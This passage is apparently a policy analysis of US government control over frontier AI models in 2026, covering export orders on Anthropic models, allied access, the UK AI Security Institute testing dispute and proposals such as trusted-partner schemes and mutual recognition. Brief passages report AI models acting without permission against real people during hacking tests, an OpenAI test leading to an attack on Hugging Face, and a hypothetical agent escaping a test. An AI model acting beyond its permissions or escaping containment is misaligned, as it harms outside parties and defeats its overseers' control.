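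In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA had started a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC could review the decision. The D.C. Circuit held that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that expulsion before SEC review was unconstitutional. It barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for seeking review had run out. The ruling was preliminary, and it let FINRA's own hearing continue and left its ordinary disciplinary system in place.

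An AI body that could immediately bar a developer from releasing any models would raise much the same problem. A short delay for more tests might be allowed, but the agency would probably need to review a ban that could ruin a company before it took effect.

A private board can be independent of the president, but the limits on private power require an agency to supervise the board's most important decisions, and the president can control that agency through the power to dismiss its officials. In Thomas's plan, the agency would also approve the private body's budget and could veto new independent board members, which would give a hostile administration several ways to apply pressure.

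The private body could still make interference harder to hide. Thomas would allow the agency to change rules only on subjects listed in the statute, after public comment and with reasons a court could review. If a model had passed a published test, officials would have to explain why they were overruling the result, which nobody had to do in June 2026. Gadinis's standards board would leave the government fewer ways to interfere, though a president might still tell an agency to stop recognising the board's standards.

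### Which decisions would become predictable

These bodies would help most with routine decisions:

| Decision | Who would probably make it | What a developer could know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the law covers a company | Congress or the supervising agency | The spending or compute threshold |
| What safety tests a model must pass | The private body, with the agency's approval | The published tests and the date of any change |
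| Whether a company follows its safety framework | The auditor | The criteria and the date of the audit |
| What happens after an ordinary violation | The private body, then the agency and the courts | The range of penalties and how to appeal |
| Whether to suspend a model in an emergency | The government | The legal grounds and time limits, if Congress sets them |

Emergency powers would probably stay with the government even if Congress adopted one of these plans. Officials may have intelligence about an attack that they cannot share with a private board, and they can order cloud companies and customers to act, not just the developer. A private suspension without prior review would also be open to the challenge that Alpine brought.

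Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary would then have decided whether to issue an emergency order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)). Three days may be too long if attackers are already using a jailbreak, so the verifier should telephone first and finish its report later.

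The same text would have barred federal officials from using any other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have made it harder for officials to bypass the verifiers with an export-control letter, though they might have argued that they had another reason, such as keeping the model from a foreign intelligence service.

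## What US decisions did to allied governments' access

Allied governments had no part in the export order of June 2026 and no way to appeal it. Their companies and security agencies lost access to the same two Anthropic models as American customers, and had to wait longer to get the stronger one back. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's testing institute, then reportedly reversed the request within weeks.

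### Why a domestic decision crosses borders

A few American companies run most of the leading models on servers they control. Customers in Warsaw and Chicago use the same service, and the developer can cut off either of them almost at once. A customer who loses access to a hosted model can no longer use it at all, whereas an airline that has bought an American aircraft can keep flying it for some time after the United States bans further sales.

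Export law also sorts people by nationality. Its usual purpose is to keep technology from rivals, but the June letter covered every foreign national, so it treated Canadians the same as Russians. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), published on the commentary site AI Frontiers, says it is plausible that the administration wanted to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone, including Americans, and used export controls to do it. If so, the harm to allies was largely a side effect of that withdrawal.

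The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5* reports that the 26 June exemption for approved American organisations also covered their foreign employees. A French engineer at an approved American power company could then use the model to look for flaws, but a French power company still could not.

American export rules had treated allies differently before. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025, put western European countries in a higher tier for access to advanced chips than much of eastern Europe, even though many countries in both groups belong to the EU single market.

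### What allies lost in June

The European Union's loss of access is the best documented. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away days later, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House. By then, American organisations had been using the original Mythos for about two months.

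The EU had probably not yet regained access to Mythos on 2 July, when Chatham House presumed it had. On 1 July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. It is also unclear whether any EU official had used Mythos before the order, so the EU may have lost only a promise of access.

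Other foreign organisations were also waiting for access. Anthropic had announced that it would extend Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. On 30 June it was still discussing with the US government when its international partners could have Mythos 5.

American and foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 on the same night and got it back on the same day, so the order did not put allied businesses at a disadvantage against American ones. Allies fared worse than Americans only in their longer wait for Mythos 5, which mattered mainly to security teams.

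AI Frontiers expected little short-term economic damage because Europeans could still use GPT-5.5 and open models that were only months behind, and European governments had not yet built American AI deeply into their administration or critical infrastructure. The forecast, made a week into the order, was right that access would probably return. Its weakness is that the best substitute was also American, and a week later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 too. Having a second American supplier helps a European company when an order targets one developer, but not when a policy covers all American developers.

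Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party in France, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The comparison exaggerates the damage, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and its users had alternatives. Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined the calls for European "AI sovereignty", meaning control over the AI a country depends on.

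Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because of their hacking risks and weak safeguards. But keeping a model out of Europe does not stop someone elsewhere from using it against European targets. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had called an earlier Mythos model "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers", which helps explain why governments wanted their own defenders to have it.

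The Commission's response was more restrained than Attal's. Regnier said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", while an EU delegation went to the United States to arrange a regular dialogue on technology. A week earlier, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other inputs for AI. They apparently still preferred working with the United States to distancing themselves from it.

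### The British testing dispute

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In May it had roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It also helps Britain's security agencies prepare for new threats. It has no legal right to see models before release, so it relies on developers to share them voluntarily.

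The dispute unfolded over about six weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5.1 for American organisations only, without first giving it to the institute |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases its Astra model, which the institute tests that week |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US has tested them |
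| 25 September | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has dropped the request |

Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic released without testing by the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The company said it was working with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that this raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models.

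The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

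That is hard to reconcile with the British institute's testing of Astra around the time of its release. Perhaps American testers had already finished with it. But if the policy did cover every model, officials had not published it, and an ally could discover it only by being refused access.

It is also uncertain whether the request caused the limit on Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it did, but Anthropic had restricted the model more than three weeks before anybody reported the request. Officials may have made the request privately in August, or agreed the limit with Anthropic separately. Either way, Anthropic's announcement shows that the government had a say in which foreign organisations got the model.

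Butcher calls the White House's message an order, while Politico and Reuters call it a request. The difference may have mattered little to Anthropic after the June order and its exclusion from defence work. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. OpenAI's response is less clear.

Britain responded by lobbying the White House. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, credits Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, with persuading it to let the institute see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again. There is less evidence for the reversal than for the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that a British official had confirmed the request, but that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the reversal.

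Only 17 days separated the two reports, so Britain probably missed few tests. But the change only gave companies permission to share their models, and the White House announced no conditions for withdrawing that permission. The institute still cannot be sure of seeing the next model in time to warn anyone about it.

By late November Anthropic was offering a newer model, Mythos 5.2, to vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions no restriction to American organisations, but it does not make clear whether the British institute tested the model before release.

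### Whether allies can build their own

European governments had reasons to reduce their dependence before June. In April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Spending has lagged behind such statements. According to AI Frontiers, the EU had scaled down its plans for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, and repeatedly delayed a law on cloud computing and AI.

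Catching up is very expensive. AI Frontiers wrote in June that Meta would spend 125 billion dollars on capital investment in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, yet its models were not as good as those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic had agreed to pay xAI 1.25 billion dollars a month to rent extra computing power.

Governments have cheaper options, but each leaves something for the United States to control:

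| Option | Likely cost and speed | What the US could still restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Download open models and run them locally | Millions of dollars, within months | New American chips, but not models already downloaded |
| Host data centres for American developers | Billions, over several years | Access to the developers' models |
| Train a frontier model | Tens of billions, over many years | New American chips |

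A government can compare these options by asking whether

K < w × (L₀ − L₁),

where K is the yearly cost of an alternative, w is the expected number of weeks per year without American models, and L₀ and L₁ are the weekly losses without and with the alternative. Suppose a cut-off costs a country 500 million dollars a week if it has no substitute and 100 million if it can switch to an open model. With three weeks of cut-off a year, the open model saves 1.2 billion dollars, far more than it would cost to keep ready.

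A domestic frontier model that removed the remaining loss would save only another 300 million dollars. At 15 billion a year, it would be a very poor investment against interruptions like the one in June. In a permanent cut-off, however, it would pay for itself if it prevented losses of about 290 million dollars a week, less than 0.1 per cent of the EU's economic output. The case for a European frontier model therefore depends on the chance of a very long cut-off, or on commercial benefits that have little to do with US policy.

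Open models are the most useful backup for ordinary work, but the best ones are Chinese, and some governments will not accept them for sensitive systems. They are also months behind the leading closed models. In cyber-defence that gap may be the most important factor, because an attacker with a newer model may find a flaw that the defender's older model missed.

AI Frontiers suggests that European countries share the cost of AI capacity, as they did with the Eurofighter jet. This could bring a larger budget, but it could also be slow. Governments set up the Eurofighter programme in the 1980s, and the aircraft did not enter service until 2003. Private companies can combine faster. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and Germany's Aleph Alpha agreed to merge, though the combined company would still have to raise far more money to compete at the frontier.

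Hosting American data centres would give Europe bargaining power rather than independence. An American developer that relied on European electricity and customers would lobby harder against an export order, but it would still have to obey it. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also make equipment or components that the AI industry needs. Their governments could threaten to withhold these goods, though doing so would be very costly for their own companies.

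Britain may become more dependent in the short term. According to Butcher, the government plans to use frontier AI to protect its departments from hackers. If it chooses American models, the next cut-off could leave those departments exposed. Keeping a second system ready, even a weaker one, would be sensible.

### The American case for keeping control

American officials can reasonably argue for helping their own defenders first. Until software makers fix the flaws that a new model can find, every additional organisation with access to the model increases the risk that information about those flaws, or the access itself, will leak.

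The risk grows with the number of organisations. If each has a chance r of a serious leak in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one among n organisations is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If r, the chance of a leak from any one organisation, is 0.1 per cent (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among the 150 organisations in the Glasswing expansion is about 14 per cent. For 100 American organisations with the same r, it would be nearly 10 per cent, so the calculation supports limiting the number of organisations and checking their security, whatever their country. Nationality matters more after a leak, because American prosecutors can charge an employee in Ohio who sells access to a model but would have to ask Portugal to extradite one in Lisbon.

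Foreign testing can also go wrong. In August the British institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted without permission against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, and it changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). American officials could fairly have cited this as a reason for caution, though the explanation they gave Politico was about securing American systems. Keeping the tests in the United States would not remove the danger, because OpenAI's own tests had led to the attack on Hugging Face in July.

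The risk of model theft is a weaker reason to exclude allies. A foreign customer who uses a hosted model never receives a copy of it, so the most valuable target for a thief is the developer's own network. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

The government may also have a motive it is less likely to discuss. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. If allied companies used the same model to find and fix flaws, they might fix some that American spies were using. There is no public evidence that this influenced either decision, but it would give officials a reason to delay sharing the model even with allies they trusted.

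President Trump has also presented American leadership in AI as an advantage over Europe, telling Axios that "we are leading everybody by a lot". Axios describes access to models as part of a more transactional approach to alliances. Bargaining with access is hard to reconcile with the security argument, because a concession such as a minerals agreement does not make an ally's network safer. It also gives officials a reason to keep their criteria vague.

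The United States would suffer much of the harm if an allied user let a dangerous model leak, and its government would have to answer to American voters. But it would also suffer if hackers broke into a British bank that trades with American ones. Chatham House argues that restricting access for allies and foreign testing institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in such a crisis. The case for giving American organisations access first is strongest in the first weeks after developers finish a model, and becomes weaker as those organisations fix their software. Officials could estimate how long the fixes will take and tell allies in confidence when to expect access.

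## How allied governments could make decisions more predictable

If American officials told allies in confidence when to expect a model, nothing would happen if they missed the date. Governments could make firmer agreements. Each step down this table would make planning easier for allied customers but take away more of Washington's freedom to act:

| Mechanism | What the leading country promises | Who checks | What a breach costs |
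|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice and consultation | To warn allies and hear their views before it restricts a model | The allies, afterwards | Embarrassment |
| Shared tests | To measure models the same way its allies do | Each country's testing institute | Allies stop trusting its results |
| Trusted-partner list or licence exception | To let approved countries or organisations use restricted models | The agency that keeps the list | Complaints, or a lawsuit if the exception is in published law |
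| Mutual recognition | To accept an ally's evaluations as equivalent to its own | A joint committee of regulators | The ally stops accepting its evaluations |
| Treaty with joint decisions | Not to cut off members without their agreement | A joint body or tribunal | Whatever penalties the treaty contains |

### Advance notice

A notice agreement might give allies 48 hours' warning of an order that would cut off their users, along with the reasons for the order and its expected duration. In an emergency, officials could act first and explain the same day. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, notes that Anthropic shut down its two models worldwide in June without advance notice. If a hospital's security team needs five days to switch to another model, two days' warning would shorten the gap in its defences from five days to three.

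The United States gives up little by giving allies advance notice of an order, because notice gives them no power to stop it. The main risk is a leak, since attackers who knew that a model was about to become unavailable might hurry to use it.

Without an agreement, allies depend on goodwill. In June a White House official said the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, but nobody was obliged to use it. The EU wanted more regular contact, and on 1 July its delegation was still working out how often to hold a technology dialogue with the United States. Axios reported that the dialogue would probably cover frontier models, chip supplies and cybersecurity. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help set the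 controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

Even rivals can consult each other. In September the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick message might stop the Chinese government from treating the accident as an attack. The channel does not give either country access to the other's models.

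### Shared tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They found that small differences in test setup could change the result. Two governments might therefore disagree about whether a model is dangerous only because one let it make more attempts at each task.

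The network can improve such methods, but it cannot make anyone hand over a closed model. Its members could test Llama because Meta had published the weights. They would need Anthropic's cooperation to test one of its unreleased models, and probably the White House's consent, as Britain found in September.

The G7 countries (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy) have also promised to work on common tests. Since 2023 they have had a voluntary code of conduct for developers under the Hiroshima AI Process, as Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports. At their summit in Evian, France, on 15–17 June 2026, the leaders agreed to share data, "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing models, according to Bitter. President Macron said several democracies would begin building a platform for common AI standards in the coming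 months, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*.

Governments that use the same test can still make different decisions. If a model scores 70 for hacking ability, the United States might restrict it under a limit of 60 while Germany allows it under a limit of 80. If German officials knew the American limit, they could at least predict the restriction. The United States could show its classified benchmark to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, with which it already exchanges signals intelligence, but might hesitate to show it to the whole G7.

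### The trusted-partner plan and the AUKUS exemption

At the G7's opening dinner in Evian, three days after the export order, representatives of several countries also raised the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the models. They discussed it mainly with Lutnick, who had signed the order. The partners could be countries or companies, a diplomat told Reuters, whose report The Jerusalem Post carried. They would use the models to strengthen their defences against hackers.

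Macron expected progress on broadening access within weeks. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that somebody could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). But the leaders issued no joint declaration on access, and a month later Bitter still described the scheme only as a "reported" initiative. No government is known to have published such a scheme by early December. The White House's September request to keep new models from Britain's testing institute also suggests that even a very close ally had no dependable right to see them.

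The G7 could copy much of a scheme from AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. American companies normally need a State Department licence to export military technology. Since 1 September 2024 they have been able to send much of it to approved users in Australia and Britain without one. The exemption has three parts that would suit AI:

- **Comparable laws.** Congress required Australia and Britain to have export controls comparable to American ones. Australia created new criminal offences for passing controlled technology to foreigners.
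- **Approved users.** A company has to enrol before it can receive anything under the exemption.
- **Excluded items.** A published list names the technology that still needs a licence, and the State Department generally aims to decide those applications within 45 days.

An AI version of the AUKUS exemption might let enrolled banks, hospitals and security agencies in Japan or Germany use a restricted model, provided their governments punished anyone who passed on access. It would be much more predictable than the list of exempt organisations that Lutnick attached to his letter of 26 June and could change whenever he liked. Congress ordered the AUKUS exemption by statute, so officials would find it much harder to cancel by letter.

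The AUKUS exemption also came almost three years after the partnership was announced, and the items it excludes may be the ones allies most want. An AI exception that excluded every model as capable as Mythos would not have helped European security teams in June.

In 1999 the State Department sharply narrowed Canada's valuable licence exemption because it feared that military technology was leaking to other countries. This gave Canada a specific problem to fix, and the department restored most of the exemption in 2001, after Canada had tightened its own law.

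### Mutual recognition and the Boeing 737 MAX

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's tests or approvals as equivalent to their own. A developer could then have its model evaluated once, for example in London, and use the result in Washington and Brussels.

Recognizing allied findings would mainly help with permission to enter a market. In June, however, the United States stopped an American model from leaving. Recognition would have helped customers only if the United States had also promised to accept an allied finding as grounds for lifting its own restriction. British testers might then have confirmed that Anthropic's new classifier blocked the jailbreak, and the Commerce Department would have had to lift the order or explain why it disagreed.

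Aviation regulators already rely on each other's safety reviews. The United States and the EU signed a safety agreement in 2008 that took effect in 2011. When the FAA certifies an American airliner, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relies on much of its work and concentrates on selected parts of the design. A joint board oversees the arrangement, and either side can suspend its acceptance if it loses confidence in the other. Each can still act immediately on a safety problem.

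EASA relied on the FAA's work when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. After the second MAX crash, in March 2019, EASA grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did, then insisted on reviewing Boeing's design changes itself. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, but EASA waited another ten weeks and added conditions of its own. EASA has examined Boeing's designs more closely since.

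European regulators had therefore imported an American mistake, but they could correct it without ending the agreement.

The same danger would apply to AI. Suppose an evaluator misses a serious flaw 20 per cent of the time. If a second evaluator simply accepts the first one's result, the chance of missing the flaw stays at 20 per cent. If the second does a separate test and its errors are unrelated, the chance that both miss the flaw falls to 4 per cent. Evaluators could compromise by repeating only the tests of the most dangerous abilities. If half of all serious flaws are in those areas, the overall chance of a miss would be

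(0.5 × 4%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 12%.

If developers need approval from two independent evaluators, more harmless models will also fail. When each evaluator wrongly rejects 10 per cent of harmless models, 19 per cent will fail at least one of the two checks. A developer could reasonably prefer a single, more accurate test.

AI evaluators are not ready for full recognition because they lack the agreed engineering standards that the FAA and EASA share. The closest existing plan covers only cybersecurity. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the United States and the EU have committed to pursue a mutual recognition agreement in that area, and suggests using it to anchor a transatlantic working group on disputes over AI export controls.

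### Joint decisions and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Under the strongest kind of agreement, the United States would share the decision itself. A treaty might let it suspend foreign access to a model for 14 days on its own, but require three of the five member governments to approve any extension. American officials would dislike having to share their intelligence with four other governments, and could fairly object that American voters would blame them if the allies refused to extend a suspension and an attack followed.

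The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum on exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods, is much weaker than this. Its 42 members, including Russia, have worked since 1996 to agree on lists of sensitive items. They tell one another about some of the exports they refuse, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and faces no formal penalty for ignoring the others. Wassenaar therefore makes it easier to predict which goods will need a licence than whether a government will grant one.

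Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement need consensus to change its export control lists, so flawed wording can take years to fix. In 2013 they added controls on "intrusion software", meaning programs designed to get past a computer's defences. Security researchers complained that the wording could cover ordinary work on finding and fixing flaws. The members took until 2017 to agree on clearer exemptions, and the United States did not bring in its own version until 2021. Frontier AI developers would have released many generations of models in those eight years.

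The German Marshall Fund concludes that bodies like the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot keep up with AI. Governments could avoid much of the delay by agreeing on a procedure in advance instead of negotiating each decision. They might spend a year settling the tests, the limits and who votes, but officials could then apply those rules to a new model within days. A small group of countries could move faster still. In September 2024 the United States imposed controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment without waiting for Wassenaar, and created a licence exception for countries that adopted equivalent controls.

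In his June essay, Amodei proposes a broader coalition of democracies. Its members would:

- share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries;
- adopt compatible safety standards;
- defend one another with AI and against hostile AI;
- refuse to use AI for repression, and keep safeguards against it.

Under Amodei's proposal, allied governments would also use trade policy to spread AI's economic benefits, but his essay includes no firm right to use another member's models. Each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so an American official could presumably still cut off a French customer. Amodei's company would benefit from easier sales to allies and tighter chip controls on its Chinese competitors.

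The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind jointly called at Evian for an American-led coalition with binding rules that would cover "structured access" to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund. That would be closer to what allies wanted in June. Even a treaty would not bind the United States completely, since presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress. President Trump left the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights in 2020, after six months' notice. That much notice would still be far better than what Anthropic's customers had in June, when they received no warning.

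### Pax Silica and supply chains

Pax Silica, the agreement that allies have signed, covers the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other inputs for AI, not the oversight of AI developers. It began in December 2025 and by the summer included 24 countries as well as the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at a Pax Silica summit. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told them that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He did not answer questions about Anthropic, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). A State Department representative saw no conflict between promoting American technology and protecting it.

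On 15 November, ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) lists America's nine partners as Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands belong to Pax Silica but are not on the list, although the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

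The signatories agreed on what needs protection, including materials, factories, software and technical knowledge, which could arguably cover AI models. But they want to stop hostile countries from stealing or buying sensitive technology, which is different from promising to share it with allies. They proposed five working groups, and members of the one on adopting advanced AI could choose to discuss access to AI models.

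The declaration creates no legal obligations like those of a treaty, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Its funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had approved or how much had been spent.

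An ally looking for a promise that it can keep using American models would find this:

| Arrangement | Access to models | Supply chains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evian trusted-partner plan | Yes | No | Discussed in June; no published scheme |
| Network of testing institutes | No, only testing methods | No | Operating, voluntary |
| US–EU technology dialogue | Expected to discuss it | Expected to discuss them | Scope still under discussion in July |
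| Amodei's coalition | No firm right | Yes | A proposal |
| San Francisco Declaration | No | Yes | Signed in November, not binding |
| US–China incident channel | No | No | Announced in September |

### Why the leading country would keep its word

The United States gains from being able to restrict a model whenever it likes, because it can protect its own networks first or ask for a concession in return for access. An American president therefore has the same trouble making believable promises to allies as a government has making them to investors at home. But while a company can sometimes ask a court to enforce a domestic rule, no court could easily make the US government allow access for customers in Lisbon.

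In return, allies could coordinate their own controls on chipmaking equipment, provide sites and electricity for data centres, or buy more American AI. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the Evian lunch that the two sides had "complementary strengths". The exchange has to be ongoing, because a country that has received everything in advance has little reason to keep its promises.

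A simple repeated game shows how much allies would need to offer. The labels and invented values are:

- *b* = 100 million dollars, what allied cooperation is worth to the United States each quarter;
- *T* = 250 million dollars, what it would gain at once by breaking its promise and cutting off allied users;
- *N*, the number of quarters for which allies then withdraw their cooperation;
- *d* = 0.9, the value today of a dollar that arrives one quarter later.

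The United States does better by keeping its promise if

*T* < *b* × (*d* + *d*² + … + *dᴺ*).

The right-hand side is the cooperation it would lose, valued today:

| How long allies withdraw cooperation | Loss to the United States | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | $90 million | Break the promise |
| 2 quarters | $171 million | Break the promise |
| 3 quarters | $244 million | Break the promise |
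| 4 quarters | $310 million | Keep the promise |
| Permanently | $900 million | Keep the promise |

So a short protest would not be enough to stop the United States from breaking its promise, but a year without cooperation would. If allies offered only 25 million dollars a quarter, even a permanent withdrawal would cost the United States 225 million, and the United States would still break the promise. It would also do so if officials cared much less about the future, perhaps because an election was near. At *d* = 0.7, permanently losing the full 100 million dollars a quarter would cost them 233 million in today's terms.

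The threat must also be believable. If the Netherlands spent a year not helping to keep chipmaking machines from China, it would harm its own security as well as America's, so Washington might doubt that it would follow through. Allied governments could more easily switch to another supplier. Private customers might switch without any government telling them to, and Macron gave this as the reason Washington should share Mythos.

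Allies would also have to act together. Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which the United States signs separate agreements with each partner. He thinks this lets Washington draw on what each country does best. But it also lets Washington settle a dispute with one ally by offering it early access, which would weaken the others' threat to withdraw.

The temptation to impose a restriction might be far greater in a real emergency. No threat in the table would deter the United States from a restriction that would prevent $2 billion of damage, and allies should not want it to. An agreement should therefore allow emergency restrictions but discourage their misuse. For example, a restriction could lapse after 14 days unless the United States showed its evidence to a joint panel, and existing allied users could get compensation if the panel found no emergency.

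Shared tests would also help allies judge whether a restriction responds to a real emergency. If they can't tell, they may punish a justified restriction or accept an abusive one. In June, allied testers could have tried the Amazon jailbreak on rival models themselves, though they would still have had to take some of the American intelligence on trust.

### Countries left outside

An agreement among allies could make their access more predictable but worsen access for everyone else. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) makes the Chinese case, calling the ten signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is politicising the supply chain. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which the agreement is partly meant to keep at a distance. Bitter more mildly criticises the G7 for claiming to set world standards with plans that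 leave out China.

The objection is stronger for countries that are nobody's adversary. Pax Silica leaves out Canada and Mexico, both neighbours of the United States. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Canada's new AI strategy promises "new alliances among like-minded countries". Other excluded countries may turn to Chinese models, which can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, according to the German Marshall Fund. The United States would then lose those customers and any influence over how they used AI.

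Allied governments' decisions would be more predictable if they published the conditions for joining a trusted-partner scheme. If the scheme required a law against passing on access, a secure testing laboratory and a promise to report incidents, Mexico or Kenya could decide whether to meet them. Amodei would admit countries gradually in this way, starting with democracies that already have similar values. But he also wants staying outside to become steadily less attractive, which neutral governments may reasonably see as pressure.

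Some countries will not qualify for years, and their hospitals and power companies often run the same software as everyone else's. Members could help them without giving them the model, by using it to find flaws in widely used programs and sending the fixes to every user. A hospital in Nairobi would then get the fix at the same time as one in Chicago.
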